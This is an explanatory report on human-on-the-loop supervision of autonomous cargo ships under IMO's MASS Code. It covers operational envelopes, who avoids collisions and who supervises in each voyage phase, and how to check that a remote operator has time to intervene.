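# Human-on-the-loop supervision of autonomous ships: setting its limits and showing that it works

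## Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of ships

In human-on-the-loop supervision, an automated system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop, change or take over the action. In human-in-the-loop control, the system does not act until a person decides or approves. Both terms developed outside shipping, and engineers now use them for ships whose navigation runs on software. Regulators call such a vessel a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), meaning a ship that can to some degree operate independently of human interaction. Its supervisor often works in a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of the ship's functions.

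The MASS Code of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has covered autonomous ships since 1 July 2026. It calls for human oversight and "ample time" to exercise it, but gives no figure in minutes or seconds (IMO, 2026). This creates a practical problem for shipowners and regulators, because the supervisor will have nothing to correct on most voyages, yet someone has to show before the ship sails that the supervisor could step in if the software makes a mistake.

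### One crossing, three arrangements

A hypothetical 80-metre container ship with nobody aboard runs a fixed coastal route between two neighbouring countries at 12 knots, while an operator ashore supervises it. At that speed, the ship covers 370 metres a minute, more than four times its length.

Another vessel, also making 12 knots, approaches at a right angle from the right-hand (starboard) side. The two are 3.4 nautical miles apart and will collide in 12 minutes if neither alters course. Under the international collision regulations, a ship must keep out of the way of a vessel crossing from its starboard side, so the container ship has to act. Its software calculates a turn of 40 degrees to starboard, starting in three minutes. The ship would then pass behind the other vessel, coming no closer than about 0.9 nautical miles.

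In the first case, the operator must approve the turn. The software displays the manoeuvre on a screen ashore, and the ship holds its course until approval arrives, whether the operator is distracted or slow or the communications link has failed. Each minute of delay past the planned moment reduces the passing distance by about 180 metres, even if the turn itself is assumed to be instantaneous. If no approval arrives in the full 12 minutes, the ships collide unless the other vessel gets out of the way.

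Under human-on-the-loop control, the same manoeuvre appears on the same screen with a three-minute countdown. The ship turns when the countdown ends unless the operator cancels the manoeuvre or orders something else. This works well if the software has assessed the situation correctly. If its sensors have missed a small fishing boat to starboard and the operator does not intervene, the ship turns towards the boat.

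In the last arrangement, the ship turns with no one watching. Seen from the water, its course, timing and passing distance are the same as when an operator ashore has a veto but does not use it. The only difference is that the operator could have stopped the turn, which the ship's track does not show.

If the operator does not respond, a system that requires approval does not act, while a system that only allows objections goes ahead. Neither default is safe in itself. Waiting for permission is often the cautious choice for a stationary machine, but a ship travelling at 12 knots keeps moving while it waits.

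### Where the terms come from

The distinction between approving and vetoing a computer's action predates the terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their manipulator arms and sensors. They set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing the whole job and deciding whether to tell anyone. At level 5, the highest level of human-in-the-loop control, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, where human-on-the-loop supervision begins, the computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.

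The point where supervision ends is less obvious. At level 7 the computer acts first and always informs the person afterwards. For a weapon, that report would usually come too late to matter. A ship's turn takes minutes, and the operator can reverse it for part of that time, so a ship that turns first and then reports can still have a human on the loop if the report arrives while the turn can still be corrected. From level 8 upwards the computer informs the person only on request or at its own discretion, and it is hard to call that person a supervisor.

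Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale and made two changes that matter for ships. The smaller change is at level 6, where the person now has a "restricted time" to veto, while the 1978 wording allowed plenty of time. The larger change is that they split a task into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and argued that designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A ship might gather and analyse radar data with no human help and still wait for a person to choose the turn. IMO's definition of a "control action" in the MASS Code lists the same four stages in nearly the same words.

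The veto-holder's job became a recognised occupation between those two publications. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs created by automation, in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". That description fits the operator of the example ship fairly well.

The terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" became common through the debate over autonomous weapons. The US Department of Defense set its policy on these weapons in Directive 3000.09 of November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes unarmed platforms, so it has no legal bearing on cargo ships, but its categories have been influential. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which analysts usually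 call human-in-the-loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can halt it, which analysts call human-on-the-loop. The definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) counts the supervised kind as an autonomous weapon despite the operator's veto. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the revision also dropped the word "human" before "operator".

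Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a crewed base or vessel against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and engage only materiel targets, evidently because an operator who had to approve each interception would act too late. A shipowner might make the same argument for letting a ship turn without approval, but it is weaker for a crossing that takes 12 minutes to develop than for an incoming missile.

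The other provision concerns lost communications. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform may not choose new targets when its link fails. It holds its fire, and this works because a weapon does no harm by waiting. The same is not true of an autonomous ship under way, so its designers have to specify what it does when the link fails.

This vocabulary is unsettled even in the weapons field, where it comes from. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised". The US definitions may also change soon. According to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),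 a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and an annual review after that.

The European Union's definitions differ more, and both are wider. Ethics guidelines published in 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence define human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of a system, and human-on-the-loop as the capability for human intervention during the design cycle, together with monitoring of the system in operation. An engineer who tuned the collision-avoidance software and a colleague who monitors its performance figures could together meet the on-the-loop definition, even if neither could stop the ship from making a particular turn. On a literal reading, an operator who can veto each turn is in the loop, because they can intervene in every decision cycle.

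The sources therefore disagree about what the human should be involved in. For Sheridan and Verplank it is the single action, for the Pentagon it is the choice of target, and for the EU group it can be the design of the whole system. The single action is the right unit for a ship in traffic, because a supervisor who cannot affect the current manoeuvre cannot prevent a collision resulting from it. Dittmann, Hansen and colleagues (2021) apply the phrase to ships in roughly this sense in *Autonomous Surface Vessel with Remote Human on the Loop*. They designed a ship's systems and its remote control centre together, so that the ship shares what it has detected about its own condition and surroundings with a person ashore who can help when needed.

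### Where the person sits, who is aboard, and who decides

"Remote", "unmanned" and "autonomous" describe different properties of a ship, although people often use them as if they were degrees of one thing. Whether a human is in the loop or on it depends only on who makes the decisions.

| Case | Where the person sits | Anyone aboard? | Who decides on the turn | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
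| An operator steers an empty ship over a video link | Ashore | No | The operator | Human-in-the-loop |
| An officer on the bridge watches the software steer and can take over | Aboard | Yes | The software | Human-on-the-loop |
| The example ship turns unless the operator ashore objects | Ashore | No | The software | Human-on-the-loop |
| Engineers work below while the software steers and nobody keeps watch | Nowhere | Yes | The software | Neither |

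The remotely steered ship in the top row has no crew, but its rudder moves only when a person moves a control. In the bottom row, there are people on board but none of them is supervising the navigation.

IMO once combined these questions in a single scale. For a study of its existing rules that began in 2018, it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy: ships with automated processes and decision support, remotely controlled ships with seafarers aboard, remotely controlled ships without seafarers aboard, and fully autonomous ships. The scale has no separate degree for human-on-the-loop supervision, so the example ship would be in the fourth degree, along with ships that nobody supervises.

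The MASS Code handles this better. It asks each owner to describe, for every mode of operation, which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which "agents" perform them, which agents supervise them, and where those agents are. It applies function by function, whether or not people are aboard, so a single ship can have a human in the loop for one function and on the loop for another. Under the Code, the example ship's navigation system may not use or change a voyage plan until the master, the one person responsible for the ship, has approved it. The Code sets no such condition for collision avoidance, so the human is in the loop for voyage planning but on the loop for collision avoidance.

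In the Code, the "agent" that performs or supervises a function can be a human or software. An owner can therefore truthfully record that a function is supervised when the supervisor is another program. To find out whether a human is on the loop, a reader has to check which agent is listed as the supervisor.

### The legal setting

Three older treaties apply alongside the Code, which supplements them. SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea of 1974, sets minimum safety standards for the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships. COLREG, the collision regulations of 1972, sets out how vessels must keep clear of one another. STCW, a convention of 1978, sets standards of training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers. Their drafters assumed that ships would have a crew on board. The Code gives an autonomous ship no privilege over a conventional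 one, so the example ship must obey COLREG, and its operators ashore need qualifications at least as high as STCW requires.

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). It is not mandatory, and nearly all its provisions use the word "should". In *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO says it plans to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. In the meantime, governments are to collect experience with the voluntary text. In *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the U.S. Coast Guard said it expected the committee to settle a framework for collecting that data at its next session, in December 2026.

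The Code covers only cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS that have systems for autonomous or remote operation, and only where the flag state's administration judges that compliance with the other rules is impracticable or insufficient. It excludes warships, government ships on non-commercial service and high-speed cargo craft. The Coast Guard gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, and IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. An 80-metre container ship is well above the threshold. Chapter I is written for international voyages, so the example ship sails between two countries. On a domestic route, whether the Code's standards apply would depend on national law.

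The Code refers to "human oversight and control" and never uses the terms "in the loop" or "on the loop". It says that people responsible for the ship's operation, aboard or ashore, should be able to understand what the system's outputs mean, supervise the system and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override "if required". These qualifiers allow both arrangements, so an operator can have oversight and control by approving every turn or by being able to cancel one.

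Listing a function as "autonomous" on a certificate is also not enough to establish what the system does when the operator does not respond. The Code applies the word to equipment that can determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and a control action may be only gathering or analysing information. A system that tracks traffic unaided but waits for permission to turn is therefore autonomous in part of its work.

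In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) asks whether any function can be completely autonomous in practice if "autonomous" means without human intervention and the Code also requires human oversight. Distinguishing approval from veto resolves part of the contradiction Friedman sees. The definition describes what the equipment can do without human intervention, and oversight describes what a person is able to do, so a ship that turns by itself while an operator watches satisfies both the definition and the oversight requirement.

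Friedman's objection to a neighbouring clause is stronger. The clause says that the responsible people should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. Read strictly, that rules out unwatched ships, and it is hard to see how even a supervised ship complies while its link is down. The Code deals with a lost link through a fallback state, a predefined condition for a ship that can no longer stay within its operational envelope (the written description of what it can do and in what conditions). This limits the danger but does not put anyone back in control. Friedman also objects, working from the draft, that the Code demands a minimum crew on board, but the adopted text lets remote operators fill those posts.

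### What makes supervision demonstrable

Supervision is demonstrable when an outsider can check, from documents, tests and records, that a named person could have intervened in time. The outsider might be a surveyor deciding whether to certify the ship or an investigator working out why it hit something. The ability to intervene has to be shown for the crossings where the operator did nothing as well as for the few where the operator stepped in.

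Under the Code, each ship's certificate comes with a record of who or what performs each function in every phase of the voyage, who or what supervises it, and where each is located. For the example ship's coastal passage, the record would show that software aboard performs collision avoidance and a remote operator at the ROC supervises it. Only one master may be responsible for the ship at any moment, so the investigator can identify who was responsible. The Code also says that remote operators should take part in validating the systems in real-case scenarios, and that simulation may not be used in place of full-scale tests. The means of override should be simple, independent of the system it overrides, and able to take effect immediately. The ship's logs should be kept for at least 30 days and be detailed enough to reconstruct its operations, including automated decisions.

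"In time" is harder to define. IMO wants operators to have "ample time", and its software provisions call for takeover "in a time frame that minimizes risk". An owner could meet the override rule with a button that works instantly and still leave the operator too little time to realise that it needs pressing. The time operators need has to be worked out for the particular ship, its route and its traffic.

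A veto is also hard to verify, because an operator who lets a turn go ahead leaves nothing to inspect. When the operator must approve each turn, the log of the crossing contains a time-stamped approval, which may have been careless but shows that somebody was there. With a veto, the log contains only an alert, a countdown and a turn, whether the operator studied the plan and agreed with it, glanced at it, or had left the room. The Code's logging provisions cover remote operations and automated decisions but do not specifically call for a record of the operator's attention. An owner who wants to prove that the operator of the example ship could have stopped the turn will need other evidence, such as trials in which the software proposes a bad turn and testers time how long operators take to cancel it.

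## Defining what the ship may do without asking

The owner has to write down which turns the ship may make on its own before anyone can test whether an operator would have stopped a bad turn. Under IMO's MASS Code, this description is part of the first step of approval and goes in a document called the concept of operations. The central part of that document is the operational envelope, which sets out what the whole ship can do and in what conditions. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) treats the envelope as the basis for dividing work between people and software, designing the operator's screens, and testing and approving the automation. A mistake in the envelope therefore affects all of these.

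### From functions to limits

The owner begins by listing the ship's functions. The Code defines a function as a task or group of tasks necessary for operating the ship, and its technical chapters range from navigation and stability to firefighting, search and rescue, cargo, mooring and machinery. Listing "navigation" as a single function is too coarse, because the Code splits it into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring, and lets the owner run each differently.

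Dittmann and colleagues started from the duties that STCW gives to watchkeepers and mapped them onto functions of the ship's systems and the remote control centre. A list that starts from the ship's equipment tends to miss what a crew does without equipment.

The same exercise identifies some duties that are difficult to automate on the example ship. STCW requires a lookout by hearing as well as by sight, so the ship needs microphones, and either software or an operator has to recognise another vessel's fog signal. The lookout must also detect people in distress, which isn't needed for collision avoidance because a swimmer is no danger to the ship. Software can easily check course, position and speed at frequent intervals. The watch officer's duty to call the master when the traffic is causing concern is harder to transfer, because it depends on a person feeling uneasy. Software would need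 a numerical threshold instead, which somebody has to choose.

Next, the owner divides the voyage into phases. A new phase begins where the surroundings change recognisably or where an operation starts or ends. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, did this for a short Norwegian route from Orkanger to Trondheim. They divided the round trip into 20 legs and port operations, 10 in each direction. Many of these were similar, so they merged them into six general situations. For three functions (energy production, cargo handling and navigation), the six situations needed only eight different divisions of work between people and software. Navigating in port and in dense traffic counted as the same job, with an operator in control both times.

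The third step assigns each function, in each phase, to a person or to software. The Code calls the resulting arrangement a mode of operation, and the concept of operations has to state the criteria and procedure for changing modes. The task allocation summary gives the details of how tasks are divided between people and software in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It should also let the administration judge each operator's workload, and it is used in deciding how many people the ship and its ROC must employ.

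A remote operator should not receive a task that nobody can do safely and effectively from the centre, or one that the administration has decided must be done on board. This rule can block a whole plan if the ship has nobody aboard. For example, if a jammed mooring line has to be freed by hand, the owner has to redesign the mooring or arrange for someone on the quay to free it.

For each assignment, the owner then names a supervisor and says where that supervisor is. The certificate's record has a separate column for this. A ship with 10 functions, three phases and two modes for each function would need 60 entries. Filling in the table is tedious, but it makes blanks and vague phrases easy to spot.

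The limits come last, and the form groups them as environmental, geographical and operational. The Code's annex suggests wind speed, sea state, visibility, water depth, current and daylight as environmental limits, and speed and range as operational ones. Traffic density and communications coverage count as geographical, since both depend on where the ship is. The owner must set connectivity requirements separately for each phase and mode, because a link that is adequate offshore can be useless in the harbour. An operator who only needs to read a planned turn and cancel it can manage with a low-bandwidth satellite link, while one who steers by video needs far more capacity and much less delay.

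Views differ on how firmly the envelope should be tied to one place. Rødseth and colleagues compared guidelines from the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five classification societies, the private bodies that set technical rules for ships and inspect against them. All but those of Bureau Veritas required the owner to name the operating area, so moving the ship could mean costly re-approval. Rødseth and colleagues would instead describe the area by properties such as depth under the keel and traffic density. A new route would then need no new case if every situation on it fell inside one already approved.

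The logic holds only if the list of properties is complete. Two straits can have the same depth, width and traffic, but one may be full of unlit fishing gear. The Code is more cautious. It includes the geographic area in the envelope and calls for repeating the affected part of the risk assessment when the concept of operations changes.

### The example ship's envelope

The table below covers one function, collision avoidance, for the example ship. Its limits are invented to show the form such entries take.

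| Voyage phase | Who avoids collisions | Who supervises, and from where | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open coast, 12 knots | Software aboard | Remote operator at the ROC, who can cancel any turn | Wind up to 15 metres a second; visibility at least 2 nautical miles, or 1 at a reduced speed of 8 knots; at most eight vessels within six nautical miles; one link in use and one in reserve |
| Ferry crossing, 12 knots | Software aboard | Remote operator at the ROC, watching this ship only | Wind as above; visibility at least 2 nautical miles; at most five vessels within six nautical miles; both links working |
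| Harbour approach, 6 knots | Remote operator at the ROC, steering | Software aboard, which warns of close approaches | Wind up to 10 metres a second; visibility at least 1 nautical mile; both links working, with a video delay under half a second |

On the open coast and at the ferry crossing, the human is on the loop and supervises while software steers. The operator takes over steering in the harbour approach, and the software monitors. Whether the ship is autonomous therefore depends on the part of the trip.

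The ferry crossing differs from the open coast mainly in what the operator has to do. If the crossing phase begins two nautical miles before the ferry route, the ship reaches the route 10 minutes later. Somebody at the ROC has to be free by then, so the conditions for entering the phase should include "an operator is available for this ship alone" as well as wind and visibility.

The table also needs a row for when the ship exceeds its traffic limit. The ship currently has no instruction for what to do if a sixth vessel appears at the ferry crossing. Rødseth and colleagues describe a suitable arrangement for dense traffic, in which the software asks the operator to take over and keeps navigating while it waits. If nobody takes over in time, the ship goes into a fallback state. For the example ship, the new row would be a second mode for the same phase, with the operator steering and a higher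 traffic limit.

### When a system leaves its domain but the ship stays in its envelope

Each autonomous or remotely operated system aboard has its own operational design domain (ODD), the conditions within which it works as intended. The idea comes from road vehicles. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), which reviews ways of describing such domains, notes that the ship's envelope also includes the capabilities of the human operators.

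Suppose the example ship's cameras can identify other vessels reliably only when visibility is at least two nautical miles. On the open coast, mist reduces visibility to one and a half nautical miles, which puts the cameras outside their domain. The radar and the receiver that picks up other ships' identification signals are still within their domains, and the envelope allows the ship to continue in these conditions at a reduced speed of 8 knots. The ship is now in what the Code calls a degraded state, because one system has left its domain but the ship can continue within its envelope. If visibility falls below one nautical mile, the ship leaves the envelope and must enter a fallback state.

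The ship has to slow down enough in mist to make a useful difference. If visibility falls from two nautical miles to one, a ship at 12 knots covers the visible distance in five minutes instead of 10. Slowing to 8 knots raises that to seven and a half minutes, which recovers only half the lost time. Poor visibility can also change which rule the software has to apply. COLREG's crossing rule covers vessels in sight of one another, though its drafters never had to decide whether a camera image counts as sight. A separate rule governs ships that cannot see each other in or near fog. An owner who permits radar-only navigation therefore has to show that the software handles both rules.

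The Code is not fully consistent about whether a degraded state is part of normal operation. It defines a degraded state as a deviation in normal operation, but it defines normal operation as anything within the envelope, which includes degraded states. Its staffing provisions count degraded states as normal operation, so the owner needs enough operators for a ship whose cameras are no longer useful, as well as for one on which everything works.

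A single fault is fairly easy to plan for, but ten systems can fail in 45 different pairs, and bad weather can degrade several systems at the same time. Heavy rain clutters the radar picture, blinds the cameras and weakens some satellite links. If an owner has approved a degraded state for each of these three separately, the ship may still end up in all three at once, leaving both the software and the operator ashore without a clear picture of its surroundings. The Code's risk assessment is supposed to cover foreseeable events that affect several systems together, and rain should be near the top of that list for a coastal ship.

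A ship can also leave its envelope while every machine aboard is working. If the operator assigned to the ferry crossing falls ill and nobody replaces them, the ship no longer meets the conditions under which the administration approved it, even though every sensor and program is still within its domain. A diagnostic system that monitors only equipment would not detect this.

These terms can mean different things in different documents, so it helps to check how each one defines them. Rødseth and colleagues found that the guidelines of ClassNK, the Japanese classification society, used "operational design domain" (ODD) for something close to the envelope of the whole ship. Depending on the document, "the ship has left its ODD" could mean that conditions are too difficult for one camera or that the voyage has to stop.

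### The dispute over levels of autonomy

Several bodies have tried to describe a ship's autonomy with a single number, which would make much of this paperwork unnecessary. IMO's earlier scoping exercise used four degrees, and the commission for navigation on the Rhine has six levels. Among classification societies, Lloyd's Register proposed seven levels, and Norway-based DNV used five for navigation functions in 2021. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) survey these scales in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*. They argue that autonomy has no levels, and that a process instead either is or is not autonomous under given conditions.

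Their example is an ordinary autopilot. In open water, with no chance of a collision for some time, it is autonomous because the operator can turn to other work. Among obstacles it is only automatic, because someone has to keep judging whether it is still safe to leave it on. If it is connected to a radar that warns the operator early enough, it is autonomous among obstacles too, until the warning. The autopilot does the same thing in all three situations, but the need for someone to watch it changes, and a numbered level of autonomy assigned to the equipment cannot express that.

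The argument against a single scale is convincing. IMO's four degrees, for instance, allowed only one classification for a ship that changes arrangement between the open coast and the harbour. The claim that autonomy is all or nothing is harder to accept. Rødseth and Wennersberg say that an operator who can veto a proposed action is still in control, so the system is not autonomous. By that test, the example ship is not autonomous on the open coast, although it is under the Code's definition. They also put approval and veto in the same category.

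Rødseth and Wennersberg acknowledge that people have built autonomy scales for different purposes, such as comparing systems, sorting existing regulations and attaching technical requirements to more advanced automation. Four broad categories may be enough for a lawyer working out which treaties assume a crew, but they are little help to an operator who needs to know whether the ship will turn by itself.

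DNV's newer *AROS Class Notations* sort functions into navigation, engineering, operations and safety. Instead of a single number, each function receives one or more modes (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy) and a location of control, which can be aboard, off the ship or both. A ship marked AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) has decision support for navigation in some parts of the voyage and supervised autonomy in others, with hybrid control from ship and shore. The same ship's machinery could be under remote control only.

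Unlike the yes-or-no answer, the modes distinguish decision support from supervised autonomy. According to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, a decision-support system gives advice that the operator may accept or ignore. Under supervised autonomy, the system acts without waiting for acknowledgement, while the operator sees its intentions in real time and can stop or override it. The first is human-in-the-loop control and the second is human-on-the-loop control. The notations, in force since January 2025, still leave out a good deal. For example, AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) does not specify the wind limit or which arrangement applies to which part of the voyage. Those details are in the envelope.

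People still often describe a ship's autonomy with a single number. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) describes the Japanese container ship Genbu as having "Level 4" autonomous navigation functions. Marine Link's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) reports that the same ship holds the notation "AUTO-Nav2(All)". The 4 and the 2 come from different schemes, and a reader who knows only the numbers might think they describe two different ships.

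A possible compromise is to work out the level of autonomy from the operating conditions. *Learning to Swim* proposes this in connection with B0, a German project that aims to leave the bridge of a crewed ship unwatched for eight hours at a time. The paper first defines the domain in which the system can operate safely, based on regulatory and technical restrictions, and then derives the level from it. This gives the level a clear basis, but it is still a summary, and two quite different domains could produce the same level.

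The new Code's definitions and forms do not include the old four degrees of autonomy, although some press coverage has applied them to it. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, says that the Code "covers four degrees of autonomy" and lists them. The idea goes back to 2021, when IMO said that a future code could be "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy", and ships of all four kinds can use the adopted text. But the forms require modes of operation, which the Code defines by whether functions are autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board. An owner who had only picked a degree would still have most of the form to fill in. Even a mode does not show whether anyone is watching an autonomous function, which is why the separate supervision column matters.

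### Limits the ship cannot sense

An experienced officer would know roughly what a limit such as "moderate traffic" meant, but software would not. Under the Code, a system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain, an alert should sound when a critical system is about to leave that domain, and remote operators should know when conditions depart from the ship's envelope. These provisions cannot work if nothing aboard can measure the limit. The Code's annex suggests a better form, "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", and leaves the owner to set X.

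Choosing X is difficult, and a count of vessels is a crude measure, since eight ships at anchor are less trouble than two ferries crossing ahead. The software also counts only the vessels it has detected, and the small boats its radar is most likely to miss are the ones an operator would most want to know about. A limit on how many vessels will pass within a given distance in the next 20 minutes would better reflect how difficult the traffic is to handle, but it would rely on predictions of what other people will do.

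Weather limits have the same weakness. A visibility sensor on the mast measures only the air around it, so it can report clear conditions until the ship enters a fog bank. Nobody aboard the example ship can look at the waves, and a wave limit based on the morning forecast is a poor guide to the sea at four in the afternoon. However, the ship can measure its own rolling and pitching, and under the Code, its stability system is already expected to do so. The ship itself could therefore check a limit set in degrees of roll, but only once the rolling had begun.

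Limits also need a margin between the point where the ship leaves a mode and the point where it can return. If the traffic limit is eight vessels, a ninth moving in and out of range will switch the mode back and forth, with an alert each time. The owner could require the count to fall to six or fewer and stay there for 10 minutes before the ship returns to its earlier mode.

Engineers have not settled how to do this well. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, published in October 2026 by IMarEST, a professional institute for marine engineers, Liam Talbot calls the design domain "the clearest example of the translation problem" between the Code and a working ship. Talbot asks which environmental parameters define the domain's boundary and how a vessel can detect that it is approaching that boundary. The Code leaves both questions to industry and regulators. Talbot accepts that this is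 right for a goal-based code, but warns that the sector could fragment if every operator, supplier and classification society answers them separately.

### Tasks nobody owns

The other common fault is a gap between assignments. Suppose the owner writes that software avoids collisions with up to five vessels nearby, and that the operator steers when there are more than eight. Each rule is clear, but nobody is responsible when there are six, seven or eight. Assignments can overlap just as easily. If software navigates whenever visibility exceeds one nautical mile and the operator steers whenever it is below two, both are in charge between one and two.

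Rødseth and colleagues turned this into a formal check. Let O be the set of all conditions inside the envelope, and let M₁, M₂ and so on be the sets of conditions in which each assignment of a given function applies. Together the M sets must cover all of O, and no two may overlap, so that every condition falls under exactly one assignment. (Their printed formula is looser than their explanation, since it rules out only conditions that fall under all the assignments at once. With three assignments, two could still overlap.) In the example, the first mistake leaves six, seven and eight vessels outside every M set, and the second puts a band of visibility inside two of them.

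They also require an entry for functions that are not in use. Cargo handling at sea is marked "inactive" instead of being left out, so a surveyor can see that it wasn't overlooked.

This check covers only functions already on the list. If the owner of the example ship never wrote down "detect people in the water", the ship would sail past a capsized dinghy even if the sets for every other function fit together. Rødseth and colleagues say that researchers are still working on how to guarantee that such a list is complete. Until they can, going through the STCW duties one by one is a reasonable safeguard, because those duties record what people on a bridge have had to do, including work that was never automated.

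## Checking that the supervisor has time to intervene

A complete task list shows who should act in every condition, but not whether that person will have time to act. To check this, the owner compares the time needed with the time available, which must be longer. The time needed is how long a person takes to notice an alert, understand the situation, decide what to do and make the ship respond. The time available runs from the first detection of a problem to the last moment when action can still prevent harm.

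If the operator of the example ship needs three minutes to intervene and an encounter leaves two, the operator cannot supervise effectively, however good the override button is. Gunhild Sætren, a professor who manages the Arctic Safety Centre in Svalbard, similarly says in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* that such control is "not just a symbolic emergency button", because it also requires authority, awareness of the situation and time.

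The owner has to make the comparison for each kind of encounter the envelope allows. An operator who has been following a ferry for ten minutes can respond faster than one who has just come back from another task, and a fast boat leaves less time than a slow one.

### Where the time goes

The table breaks down the time needed for the example ship. The figures are invented and are for an operator who is on duty but a short walk from the desk when the alert sounds.

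| Step | Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 | The software confirms the problem and sounds an alert, and the operator notices it |
| Link delay | 5 | Data travels to shore and the order travels back, with an allowance for resending |
| Reaching the station | 30 | The operator returns to the desk and opens the right display |
| Understanding | 75 | The operator works out what the other vessels are doing and what the software plans |
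| Deciding | 30 | The operator accepts the plan, cancels it or chooses something else |
| Commanding | 10 | The operator enters and confirms the order |
| Ship's response | 20 | The rudder moves and the ship starts to turn |
| **Total** | **180** | |

Entering the order takes only 10 of the 180 seconds, so a quicker override button would save very little time. Understanding the situation takes longest, at 75 seconds, and is easy to underestimate. The Code's definition of situational awareness covers perceiving the surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. An operator who has just found the other vessel on the screen has completed only the first of these. A well-designed alert can speed up understanding, but the operator still has to check whether the software has interpreted the scene correctly.

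An 80-metre ship takes much longer than 20 seconds to complete a turn, so the 20 seconds allowed for the ship's response cover only the start. The room the ship needs to finish turning determines how late the turn can begin, and therefore how much time is available. An owner who leaves the rest of the turn out of both the time needed and the time available will overestimate the margin.

Car researchers use similar words for shorter intervals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of studies in which drivers take back control from automated cars, measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. It needed a definition because earlier studies gave the same interval different names. This measure would leave out the example ship's response and the time its software spent confirming the problem, so a figure from a car experiment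 cannot simply replace the 180 seconds.

Cancelling a turn before it starts takes slightly less time because the ship does not have to respond. An operator who starts away from the desk needs 160 seconds, which leaves only 20 seconds to spare in the starboard crossing, where the countdown lasts three minutes.

These calculations all assume that an alert sounds. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists four ways an encounter can unfold for a remote operator. In three, the system detects the problem, and the operator approves its solution, rejects it or receives none. In the other, only the operator detects the problem. Without an alert, the operator could take several minutes, instead of the 10 seconds allowed for the alert, to notice the problem, or might never notice it. A human supervisor could add most in this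 case, because software that has missed a fishing boat will not raise an alarm about it. An owner who times only responses to alerts will not find out whether, or how quickly, supervisors notice what the software has missed.

Even when alarms sound, it can be hard to say when the time available to intervene began. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) recounts how the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power off Norway on 23 March 2019. Between five and nine that morning, its four diesel generators registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each clearing within seconds. At 13:37, in heavy weather, another alarm showed that one generator was losing oil pressure. The generators began to shut down automatically at 13:45, and the ship blacked out at 13:58.

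The crew had 21 minutes before the blackout counting from 13:37, or nearly five hours or more counting from the morning's alarms. The extra hours were useful only if somebody recognised those alarms as a sign of trouble. An owner should therefore count from the first signal that a competent operator would treat as a problem, which may come much later than the first entry in the log.

### Why an average is not enough

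Suppose the owner of the example ship runs 20 trial takeovers. The operator needs 90 seconds in the 15 trials where they are at the desk, and 300 seconds in the five where they are busy elsewhere. If an encounter leaves 180 seconds, the operator would have been too late in a quarter of the trials, yet the encounter would pass a check based on the average time of about 143 seconds.

The owner should use a high percentile of the operator's response time rather than the average, such as the time within which the operator responds in 95 or 99 takeovers out of 100. The choice depends on how often the ship needs help. If an operator has to intervene 100 times a year and each encounter leaves exactly the 95th-percentile time, about five interventions a year will come too late. If each leaves the 99th-percentile time, about one will. However, measuring rare delays takes many more trials than measuring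 an average.

Timing complete takeovers, from detection to the ship's first movement, avoids having to guess how the delays at each step combine. Adding up a slow time for each step overestimates the total if the delays are unrelated, because few operators are slow at everything in the same takeover. But the delays may be related, since a tired operator may well be slow to notice, to understand and to decide.

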